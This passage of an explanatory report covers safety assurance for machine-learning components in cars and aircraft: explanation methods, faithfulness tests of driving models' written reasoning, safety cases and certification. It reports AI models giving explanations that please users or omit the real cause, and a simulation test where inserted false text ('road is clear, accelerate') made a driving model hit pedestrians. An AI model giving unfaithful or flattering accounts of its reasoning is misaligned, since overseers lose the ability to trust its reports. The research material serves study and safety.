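crossing: ½ × [(0.3 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.5)] = 0.3

They add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. More than a third of that rise comes from the crossing, which suggests that the network may miss people who cross elsewhere.

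The result depends on what the engineer puts in place of a hidden feature. Suppose the engineer hid the crossing with a grey patch. If painting in ordinary tarmac instead raised the "person only" confidence from 0.5 to 0.7, the shares would become 0.6 and 0.2, even though the network is the same. The number of combinations also doubles with each added feature, so programs normally test a sample of them.

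A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one, such as a neural network. The best-known method, LIME, repeatedly hides random parts of an image, records the network's outputs, and fits a weighted sum that matches them for images close to the original. Engineers can read the weights directly, but the weights describe the surrogate, which may differ from the network.

Some developers train a second model to produce explanations in words, which adds the risk that it will learn to give explanations users like rather than accurate ones. In *A Survey of Explainable AI*, Gomes, Liu and colleagues (2023) imagine a faulty car that stops whenever it rains. If the developers train the second model on users' reactions, it may learn to say the car stopped for a red light, because users prefer that answer.

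Developers can also make a model interpretable by design. In 2019, Chaofan Chen, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. A pedestrian detector of this kind might show that it detected a person because one patch of the image resembled a stored picture of a leg. This explanation is more informative than a heat map because the network uses the comparison to calculate its result. However, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that such a network can rate two patches as similar even when they look different to people.

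Other researchers study the features inside an ordinary network. They look for units, or combinations of units, that respond to something recognisable, such as stripes, and can then suppress that response to see whether the detection disappears. In 2021, Judy Borowski and colleagues tested how well people understand single units. People studied images that strongly activated a unit, then chose which of two new images would also activate it. They were right 92 per cent of the time after studying natural images and 82 per cent after studying images that a computer had generated to activate the unit. Guessing would give 50 per cent. So people can learn what many units respond to, but a detector combines the responses of thousands of them.

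EASA takes its examples of such methods from the earlier report by Cima and colleagues. It calls them illustrative because it expects better methods to emerge.

### Systems that explain themselves

An engineer can run these methods in an office, but a driver's question comes up on the road. Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems*, proposed a loop called MAB-EX (monitor, analyse, build, explain) for answering it. In their example, a controller at some roadworks tells a car to stop, although the driver can see nothing in the way. The loop has four steps:

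1. Monitor: record the car's position and the controller's commands.
2. Analyse: decide whether somebody needs an explanation, either because the driver has asked or because the car has done something unusual.
3. Build: find the cause in an explanation model, which links events to possible causes. This could be a tree with "vehicle stops" at the top and a condition to check on each branch.
4. Explain: put the cause into a form that suits the recipient.

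Here the driver would learn that another car is already in the narrow section and that an emergency vehicle is on its way.

The method suits hand-written software because engineers know the possible causes. In the braking car, it could correctly report that the planner braked because the network had marked a pedestrian 24 metres ahead. That explanation of the planner's decision would still be correct if the network had mistaken the shadow of a bridge for a pedestrian, but the driver would get the message "pedestrian ahead" when no pedestrian was there.

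Blumreiter and colleagues also acknowledge that a hand-made tree covers only events its designers foresaw. They suggest updating the model when something new happens, though the explanation might arrive too late for the first driver who encounters it. Later work has made the models easier to build. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) extracts them from timed automata, which are formal descriptions of a system's states and timing. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) describes a version that uses a digital twin, a simulated copy of the machine.

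### Do heat maps depend on what the network learned?

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues published two simple tests of heat maps. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another. This destroys what the network has learned, so its heat maps should change. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

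Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps looked much the same even after the researchers randomised the network's upper layers. The maps had looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, which a basic edge detector can do without any training. An engineer who sees the outline of a pedestrian might therefore conclude that the network has learned to recognise people, even though a network with randomised upper layers would produce nearly the same picture.

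Passing these tests shows that a heat map depends on the network's training, but not that it highlights the real cause of a particular output. To check that, the engineer has to change the highlighted part of the image and run the network again.

### Cars that give reasons in words

Some end-to-end driving models now write a sentence such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing" before they produce a path for the car. This looks like the ideal explanation, and it might restore some of the visibility engineers lose when there are no longer separate parts to inspect.

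Writing out reasons can improve a model's driving. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA that does this. The developers compared two small versions, only one of which they had trained to write its reasons. Each version predicted six possible paths for the next six seconds. The path closest to the human driver's was on average 0.79 metres away from it with written reasons and 0.83 metres without. In further training, the model earned a reward when a program found that its written decision matched its path.

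A model's written reasoning can improve its driving, or match it, without causing its decisions. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision. They had an annotator compare 200 responses from Alpamayo driving models before and after reward-based training. The training often improved the path even when the written reasoning did not improve or got worse.

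An experiment can test whether a model's text causes its driving by changing only the text. In a driving simulator, *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took a passage that a model called ORION had written before braking and inserted it at other moments on an empty road. This shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds by an average of 0.44 metres. Shuffling the words into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres. ORION's own text had agreed with its speed in at least 74 per cent of cases in every kind of scenario, but the meaning of the text did not cause the driving.

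Alpamayo 1.5, a later NVIDIA model, did respond to the meaning of the text. It planned a shorter path when given text about a pedestrian who was not there, and a longer one when given an instruction to accelerate. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the simulator's images were unfamiliar to this model, which probably exaggerated the effect of the text.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from real roads to compare the effect of altering a model's text with the effect of blanking out its cameras. Changing the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's text moved its path 14 to 19 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did. For ORION and another model, AutoVLA, changing the meaning had on average 3 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras, while deleting the text or replacing it with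 meaningless filler had 16 per cent. For these two models, the presence of text therefore mattered more than its meaning.

A model whose cameras show a clear road should ignore a sentence about a pedestrian, so a weak response to false text is not always a fault. Nguyen and colleagues tested the more dangerous case by inserting "road is clear, accelerate" when a pedestrian or stopped car was ahead. Alpamayo 1.5 had always stopped when it wrote its own text. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and one in the middle of the lane in three out of four, but it never hit a stopped car. They conclude that text is a better explanation if it influences the driving, but that an error in it can then cause a crash. Engineers could reduce the danger with an independent monitor that brakes for obstacles regardless of the text.

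Manalu and colleagues also changed the camera images instead of the text, erasing objects that the models had given as reasons, such as a stopped lorry. The new explanations no longer mentioned the missing objects, which is encouraging, but the new path did not always follow the new explanation. In one case, the explanation changed from moving right to moving left, while the path stayed about the same.

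In the models' unaltered output, when Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, its path ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. The measure may account for some of the mismatches, because a car that moves slightly right on a road that bends left can still end up on the left. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes, although the meaning of the text had little effect on its driving. AutoVLA also receives route instructions, so an instruction to turn left could produce both the text and the turn.

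Language models used outside driving have a similar weakness. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are old now, but the experiment shows that a fluent explanation can leave out the factor that decided the answer.

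Training can help make written reasoning more faithful. Foutter and colleagues trained a second model to check whether each step in the reasoning fits the scene, the step before it and the final path, and rewarded the driving model for passing. This improved their measure of faithfulness by 4 per cent over training that only matched words to actions, and made the model 1.6 times as responsive to artificial rare events. They acknowledge that a model could pass every check and still reach its decisions in some other way. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that long written reasoning is also too slow for real-time driving, and that a faster model trained on such reasoning may keep the better driving but lose the faithful explanation.

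### Do explanations help people?

Even a correct explanation improves safety only if somebody does something better because of it. The evidence that explanations help developers is mixed. When Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016, they deliberately trained a bad network to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its predictions to 27 students who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted the network at first, but only three did after seeing which parts of the images it used. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

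In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues ran a harder test, in which people acted as quality testers for a company that sells networks for recognising dog breeds. Some of the networks were defective. The testers mostly failed to identify the defective ones from the heat maps, and relied on whether the predictions were right. The results may differ because snow is easy to recognise as a wrong reason. A pedestrian detector that relies on zebra crossings would probably be easy to catch too, but one that relies on a slight blur in the background would not.

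The closest experiment to the braking car is a 2015 simulator study by Jeamin Koo and colleagues. In it, 64 people drove a simulated car that could brake by itself, and they heard different spoken messages. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ("The car is braking") drove worst. Those who heard only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") drove better and liked the message most. Those who heard both drove most safely but also had more negative feelings. The messages came before the car braked, which was possible because a computer controlled the obstacles, but a real car would not have time for this in an emergency.

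Explanations have a less certain effect on trust. In 2019, Na Du and colleagues tested 32 people in a simulated self-driving car and found that they trusted it more if it explained its actions before taking them. Moritz Körber and colleagues instead gave drivers explanations after the car had asked them to take over the wheel. The drivers felt that they understood the requests better but did not clearly trust the car more. Neither result shows that the drivers' trust was well placed, which would require them to trust the car more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

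In a 2016 study by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, people directed simulated unmanned vehicles with help from a computer that recommended two plans for each mission. Its first choice was wrong in three missions out of eight. When the computer displayed its reasoning and its uncertainty, people were better at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones, and they took no longer to decide. Blumreiter and colleagues cite a related result, in which explanations gave operators of autonomous underwater vehicles a more accurate understanding of what the vehicles were doing and why.

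Explanations can also make people rely too much on a system. Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people do tasks such as judging whether a review was positive, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explaining the advice made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong, and their final answers were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's confidence. In experiments with 3,800 people, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing the workings of a simple model that predicted flat prices made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

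One likely reason for the difference is that Mercado's operators could check the computer's reasoning against other information, such as new intelligence reports. A driver who can see the road can also check "obstacle ahead", but a pilot in cloud may have nothing to check an explanation against and could easily take a confident sentence as evidence. None of these experiments tested working air traffic controllers or grid operators, who have more training than most participants and often more time than a driver.

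### Is an explanation necessary?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explanations of opaque ones. An explanation from a separate model must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the original, nobody would need the original. If the separate model agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, an engineer who relies on it will be misled in up to one case in ten, without knowing which. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are less accurate. For example, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts have used.

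Rudin's argument is persuasive for the braking car's planner, where the equations of motion are accurate and anyone can check them. It is weaker for the camera, because the re-arrest example uses a short table of facts about each person, while the individual pixel values in an image mean nothing by themselves. Networks that compare images with stored examples partly solve this problem. But engineers would have to show that such a detector misses no more pedestrians than an opaque one, because choosing a clearer detector that missed more would injure people.

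Others argue that tested performance matters more than explanation. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium still lacks a full explanation, but trials showed that both help patients. By the same reasoning, a self-driving car that hits very few people is better than one that hits more but can explain its decisions.

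That holds for what the tests cover, but a drug trial can measure the outcome that matters in a few thousand patients, whereas a carmaker might need hundreds of millions of miles of driving to measure deaths. The network may also have learned a cue that works on every street in the test but not elsewhere. An explanation can reveal such a cue before anyone is hurt, so explanations are most valuable in the situations that tests rarely cover.

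A third group holds that explanations can support a safety argument but cannot establish safety on their own. In 2022, Yan Jia, John McDermid and colleagues at the University of York used explanation methods as evidence at several points in a safety argument for a model that advises doctors on when to take patients off a ventilator. They concluded that the methods were valuable but not enough to assure safety. EASA takes a similar position. It treats learning assurance, the evidence that developers trained and tested a model properly, as a prerequisite, and considers explanation impractical without it.

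This view fits the experiments best. When the Shapley values suggest that the network relies on zebra crossings, the engineer has only a hypothesis. To test it, the engineer collects images of people crossing elsewhere and counts how many the network misses. If it misses many, the engineer retrains it and counts again to see whether the repair worked. A wrong explanation wastes some effort under this procedure, but it could put a dangerous car on the road if the engineer offered it as proof of safety.

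The procedure does not cover accident investigation, because a good test record cannot show what happened in a particular crash. The investigator needs the car's log, which no one can create after the crash. Recording the camera images, the network's bounding boxes and the planner's commands is therefore worthwhile whichever side is right about opaque models.

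## How does evidence become a safety case and a certificate?

By the end of development, the maker of the braking car may have hazard analyses, test results, a few proofs, a monitor and heat maps. None of these shows by itself that the car is safe. Somebody has to explain in a safety case how they fit together, and a separate authority has to decide whether the explanation is good enough. Most of these authorities are still writing their rules for learned components.

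### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "the car's automatic braking is acceptably safe on city streets at up to 45 mph". The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to settle with evidence. The maker also writes down any assumptions the argument relies on but does not prove. Many engineers draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Rectangles represent claims, circles represent evidence and ovals represent assumptions.

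After explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required the operators of offshore platforms to write safety cases. Each operator had to explain why its own platform was safe, instead of just following a list of rules. This approach suits learned components because nobody has yet agreed on a list of rules for them.

### The braking car under AMLAS

In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at York published a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Each of its six stages produces part of the safety argument and the evidence for that part. The method begins after engineers have done a hazard analysis of the whole system.

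Suppose that analysis has produced the requirement that at most 1 in 100,000 dangerous encounters with a pedestrian may end in a collision. The car also has a radar, which its engineers expect to catch 99 of every 100 pedestrians whom the camera network misses. The six stages might then go like this:

1. Scoping. The engineers work out how much of the car's safety depends on the network. With the radar's help, it may miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000.
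2. Safety requirements. They restate that limit as something they can measure. At 45 mph, the network must mark a pedestrian in three images in a row before the distance falls to 30 metres, and must place them to within a metre. The same limit applies at dusk, in rain and for people in wheelchairs.
3. Data management. They specify separate data for training, for the developers' own tests and for the final verification, and argue that each set is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
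4. Model learning. The developers record why they chose this network and these training settings, and test it as they go.
5. Model verification. People who did not train the network test it on data that the developers have never seen.
6. Deployment. The engineers install the network in the car, check that it still meets its requirements there, and decide what the car should do when an image looks unlike the training data.

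A fragment of the argument from the fifth stage could read:

- Claim: the network misses at most 1 in 1,000 wheelchair users at dusk.
- Argument: a clean record over enough independent encounters puts an upper limit on the miss rate.
- Evidence: 3,000 encounters with wheelchair users at dusk, and no misses.
- Assumption: the wheelchairs, streets and weather in the test resemble those that the car will encounter.

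The figure of 3,000 comes from the rule of three, at 95 per cent confidence. If the engineers list ten such conditions and want the same assurance for each, they need 30,000 encounters. That is a lot of testing, but a test track and a good simulator could provide much of it.

Borg and colleagues followed all six stages in the safety case for SMIRK, their simulated braking system. But AMLAS covers only the learned component, so the claim about the radar has to come from elsewhere in the car's safety case. If that claim is false, the figure of 1 in 1,000 cannot be relied on.

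### Looking for reasons to be wrong

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger that most likely caused the fire. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

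Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that safety cases in general carry a risk of confirmation bias. People whose task is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

Defenders of safety cases reply that engineers can record the doubts in the argument itself. They call a recorded doubt a defeater, and the case is unfinished until someone has answered every defeater or openly accepted the risk. John Goodenough and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute developed a version called eliminative argumentation, in which confidence grows only as engineers eliminate reasons for doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby also make defeaters central to their approach, Assurance 2.0.

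For the braking car, an assessor could raise at least three defeaters:

- The claim may be false. In one trial, the network missed a wheelchair user under a rain cape.
- The evidence may be bad. Some of the test streets also appear in the training data.
- The reasoning may not hold. Heavy rain can impair the radar as well as the camera.

The third doubt changes the numbers. Suppose 5 per cent of the network's misses happen in heavy rain, when the radar misses half of those pedestrians, and that it misses 1 in 100 otherwise. The radar then fails to catch

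0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0345

or about 3.5 per cent of them. The collision rate is more than three times the target, even though the network meets its own requirement exactly. The engineers could improve the sensors, tighten the network's limit, or make the car drive more slowly in heavy rain. Any of these would be a real change to the car, which a purely confirming argument would never have prompted.

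This reply is good, but it only partly answers Leveson. A team that wants to finish can record weak doubts and dismiss them, so some of the doubts should come from people whose pay does not depend on the launch date. The number of answered defeaters does not measure safety either. Some engineers want to calculate a single probability that the whole case is right. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway at NASA examined a dozen proposed methods and found that they could produce implausible results.

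### Learning assurance and the W

Aviation authorities rely less on free-form arguments. They normally set objectives for the development process, and the applicant shows that it has met each one. The existing objectives do not fit data-driven development, as the industry's own gap analysis found, so EASA has added the concept of learning assurance. It covers all the planned, systematic work done to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The network must meet its requirements, cope with new data and tolerate disturbances.

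The steps form a W, because engineers go through the V-model's descent and climb twice. Suppose the product is a camera system that looks for other aircraft:

1. Going down the first stroke, engineers turn the requirements for the aircraft into requirements for the "AI/ML constituent", meaning the network and the ordinary processing around it. They define the conditions it must handle, including details such as the camera's brightness and the blur from vibration.
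2. They collect and label the images. They must be able to trace where each image came from, and must keep the training, validation and test sets independent.
3. They choose the type of network and the measures of success, and train it.
4. Going up the second stroke, they test the trained network on the test set and estimate how it will perform on images that nobody has collected.
5. Going down again, they convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, which may use less precise numbers than the computer that trained it.
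6. On the final climb, they verify the converted network, independently check the earlier work on data and training, and test the constituent against its requirements. Ordinary aviation methods take over from there.

The second V exists because a network can pass every laboratory test and then change slightly when it is transferred to the aircraft. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that engineers have to run the network inside the larger system or software to check for such changes, because they cannot do so at the level of single hardware or software items.

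For the fourth step, EASA wants a quantified bound on generalisation, which is performance on new data. One simple bound, Hoeffding's inequality, applies when the test images are independent and come from the same conditions as those in use:

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where *n* is the number of test images and δ is the probability of drawing a test set so lucky that the bound fails. With 10,000 images and δ at 5 per cent, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. A network that missed 1 per cent of aircraft in the test could therefore miss up to 2.2 per cent in use. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. Sharper formulas exist for rare errors, but they rest on the same assumptions.

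EASA also limits how critical the first learned components may be. Aviation engineers give each item a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. At first, EASA will not accept learned components at level A or B, because operating experience is limited and the agency lacks agreed methods for some of the hardest objectives. Applicants may not lower the level of items inside the constituent either.

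The cut-off also roughly matches what testing can show. Aviation rules for large aircraft generally allow a "major" failure, the kind that defines level C, about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic failure about once in a billion. By the rule of three, supporting the first rate takes 300,000 failure-free hours, which a fleet could fly, but testing cannot come close to supporting the second.

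Learning assurance sets objectives but mostly leaves the methods to the applicant. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen et al., 2026) develops its own procedure for defining a network's operating conditions and tests it on a collision-avoidance system similar to ACAS Xu. The procedure produced a more detailed definition than earlier attempts, but met only some of EASA's objectives. The paper also had to deal with a term that is easy to misread. In the car industry, "operational design domain" means the conditions for the whole vehicle, while EASA uses the term for the learned constituent and calls the conditions for the whole system the "operational domain".

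An applicant who chooses the methods must also persuade EASA that they are adequate, so in practice learning assurance requires much of the reasoning that goes into a safety case.

### Europe's rules are still proposals

EASA's concept papers are non-binding guidance. The agency published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that, as of September, the agency had not responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. AIN had reported that it would come in 2026, but it had not been published by September.

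EASA meanwhile released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says it adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. It also covers "advanced automation", where the human user may be somewhere else or absent. EASA is therefore drafting guidance for harder systems before the rules for easier ones are final. That makes some sense for research planning, but it does not help a company that needs to know what will satisfy an inspector this year. Until the rules arrive, EASA can handle applications one at a time through special conditions based on the concept papers.

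One of EASA's principles could make AI-written proofs easier to use. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) says that an AI tool may not need qualification (the formal approval of a development tool) if its output is fully and independently verified. An AI that writes a proof for a separate program to check seems to fit that description well. An AI that labels training images fits it only if people or another program check all the labels.

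### The standard that is not there yet

Regulators usually accept a joint industry standard as a way of meeting their rules, as they do for conventional software. The planned standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is a single document that has not yet been published. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE reported that they were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE expects the supporting information and worked examples by June 2027.

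The first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. For aircraft, it goes up to level C. For air traffic systems, the 2025 draft allowed some assurance levels that EASA's concept paper excludes, so the two documents would need to be reconciled.

In its slides, the committee also treats a deployed model as software, which is either correct or not, but equates safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds and accepting some error, without reconciling the two. An aircraft detector allowed to miss 1 per cent of its targets would still count as correct when it missed one. That may be a reasonable rule for certification, but the engineers who design the rest of the aircraft still need to plan for misses.

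### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works project by project and expects general standards to follow. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety keeps existing methods wherever they work, starts with low-risk uses, and separates "learned" systems, which are fixed before use, from "learning" ones, which keep changing. When a project raises a new question, the FAA and the applicant settle it in a document called an issue paper.

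Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such project at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. Collins built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing power. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is at level D, the lowest level for functions that affect safety. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed in an approved issue paper on how this evidence could meet its requirements. The agreement covers the method and does not certify a finished product, but it shows that the FAA can accept evidence about a neural network under its existing process.

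The two agencies differ most over what evidence should persuade them. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft standard puts too much emphasis on how people develop a model and too little on the model installed on the aircraft. The FAA wants requirements and evidence on that model, such as its expected error, sensitivity to small input changes, and behaviour inside and outside its intended conditions. EASA's main worry about the standard is that it will arrive too late to support the European rules.

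The FAA has a point, since a careful process can still produce a bad detector. At level D, tests of the finished model may be nearly enough, but at higher levels any regulator will have to rely more on the process, on proofs or on backups. Manufacturers would be worst off if they had to prepare two different sets of evidence for the same network. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who all work for manufacturers, warn that this could make some products too expensive to build.

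*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository, covers three years of research that ended in September 2024 and still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems confidently.

### Roads and factories

Four documents matter most outside aviation:

| Document | Scope | What it asks for |
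|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Road vehicles that can be hazardous when nothing has broken | A search for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements for the AI, control of its data, an argument that its remaining errors are acceptable, and monitoring after sale |
| UL 4600 (2020, third edition 2023) | Vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision | A safety case for the whole product, independent assessment, and measurements that show whether the case still holds in use |
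| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | AI in or around safety functions in any industry | No binding requirements; a way to sort AI by how well existing safety methods fit it |

ISO 21448 classifies situations as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. A hazardous situation involving a wheelchair user at dusk moves from unknown to known when a tester discovers the problem, and becomes harmless once engineers have fixed it. The standard explicitly includes unknown situations, but engineers still need statistical methods to estimate how large that category is.

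ISO/PAS 8800 applies the same thinking to the learned component and connects it with ISO 26262. It is the closest of the four to AMLAS. UL 4600 contains long lists of things that a safety case should consider, which help prevent omissions. It sets no numerical pass mark, so two companies could both follow it and accept different levels of risk.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 puts AI into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first. They are not enough for the second, but engineers can identify the required properties and extra methods for achieving them. No such methods are known for the third. A small controller that a verifier can check completely might belong in the first class, and the pedestrian detector at best in the second. In the report, the scrutiny an AI needs also depends on how it is used. An AI that decides when to brake needs more scrutiny than one that cannot affect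 the brakes. The report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, turns this guidance into requirements, with further parts for guidance and examples.

The legal force of such documents varies. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if it later finds a defect. In Europe, an authority must approve a type of car before its maker can sell it.

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. As adopted, its high-risk requirements apply to AI safety components in many regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. The Act applies to cars and aircraft indirectly, through their own safety laws, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 for that purpose.

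The EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers most industrial robots, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Manufacturers may dispute whether those words cover a network that stops learning before sale. If the words exclude such networks, the requirement would not apply to many of the learned components now in use.

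### PilotEye

PilotEye is a camera system for small aircraft. Its neural network looks for other aircraft, birds, gliders and drones, including those that transmit no signal, and warns the pilot. The Swiss company Daedalean developed the network, and the American avionics maker Avidyne supplied the computer and display. PilotEye is a relatively easy first test for machine learning that recognises things in images, because the network is fixed before installation and the pilot still keeps a lookout.

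Daedalean was also unusually well prepared for PilotEye's trial of learning assurance because it had helped invent the approach. It worked with EASA on the report that first set out the W-shaped cycle, and AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* says that a second joint project used visual traffic detection as its example. EASA drew on both projects for its first guidance.

In December 2021, Avidyne applied for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design. According to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*, the FAA led the work, EASA validated it at the same time, and the target was level C. The partners used both the new methods and the existing aviation standards for systems, hardware and software. In Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*, Daedalean explained that regulators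 treat work as not done if the evidence for it is missing.

The expected certification date kept moving. An early roadmap from Daedalean put certification of traffic detection in 2023 and of a level B emergency landing system in 2024. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* later gave early 2025. By mid-2025, the expected date was the end of that year, according to AIN's sponsored article *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager thought early 2026 was possible.

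The regulators' review had four audits, which in such projects normally cover the plans, the development, the verification and the final product. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* reported that the system had passed the first two and that the third was due to begin in the summer of 2025. If the audits followed the usual order, the regulators had accepted the plans and the development work but had not finished reviewing the test evidence.

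On 5 August 2025, Destinus, a European maker of military drones, agreed to buy Daedalean. AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Acquires AI Pioneer Daedalean* (2025) put the price at about $225 million in cash and shares. Destinus (2026) announced on 5 January that it had completed the purchase. It said that work on civil aviation would continue, but that the purchase would speed up AI for interceptors, cruise missiles and drone swarms. Daedalean's former chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, took charge of Destinus's military programmes.

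The announcement describes Daedalean's technology as "certified" but does not name a certificate. Five years after the application, there is no public sign that either regulator has issued one for PilotEye.

Neither the companies nor the regulators have published the reasons for the delay, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The method may be at fault. The Collins network replaces a known algorithm, so engineers can say what the correct cruising altitude is for any input, but they have no such formula for an image that contains a distant glider. The two projects suggest that regulators can assess neural networks, and that the difficulty is showing that a perception network has been trained and tested on a wide enough range of real-world conditions. But no regulator has announced that PilotEye failed an audit, and a slow project is only weak evidence that the method cannot work.

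The regulators probably account for some of the delay. They were auditing the project while the standard that would normally define sufficient evidence was still a draft. Gouverneur told AOPA that no practical test of the new concepts had begun before PilotEye, and that the two agencies were watching each other's progress to stay aligned. The first applicant has to pay for much of that learning, which will benefit later applicants.

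Daedalean had little commercial reason to keep paying for certification. Hughes (2023) reported that the company expected about a hundred installations a year after certification. If the certificate cost $20 million in all, recovering that over ten years of sales at that rate would add $20,000 to the price of each system, which is a lot for the owner of a small aeroplane. Military customers do not need a civil certificate, and in an interview with Scerri (2025), Gouverneur called the "non-certified military markets" excellent proving grounds for the technology.

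The market explanation has the clearest public evidence of the three, because the sale and the new military work are on record. But it cannot explain why the 2023 date slipped, because that happened well before the sale. A list of the questions the auditors still had open in the summer of 2025 would help separate the causes. The method needs work if most of them were about missing images of rare aircraft, but if most were about which documents to submit, a published standard would remove much of the problem for the next applicant.

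## What does the record of systems in use show?

PilotEye still has no public certificate, but Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has offered driverless taxi rides to the public since 2020. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and a driverless-taxi company generally needs at most a state permit, so these cars went into service while engineers were still working out how to assure their safety. The cars have since produced the largest field record of machines that depend on learned components.

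### Waymo's crash rates

On its safety data page, Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes with those of all human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
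|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 per cent |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 per cent |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 per cent |
| Airbag opens in the vehicle being counted | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95 per cent |

Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, where average drivers would have had 93 over the same distance. They had even fewer serious-injury crashes, about 3 against an expected 58, so by a standard calculation the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent. Waymo doesn't count a serious-injury crash until it obtains a police report, so the number could rise.

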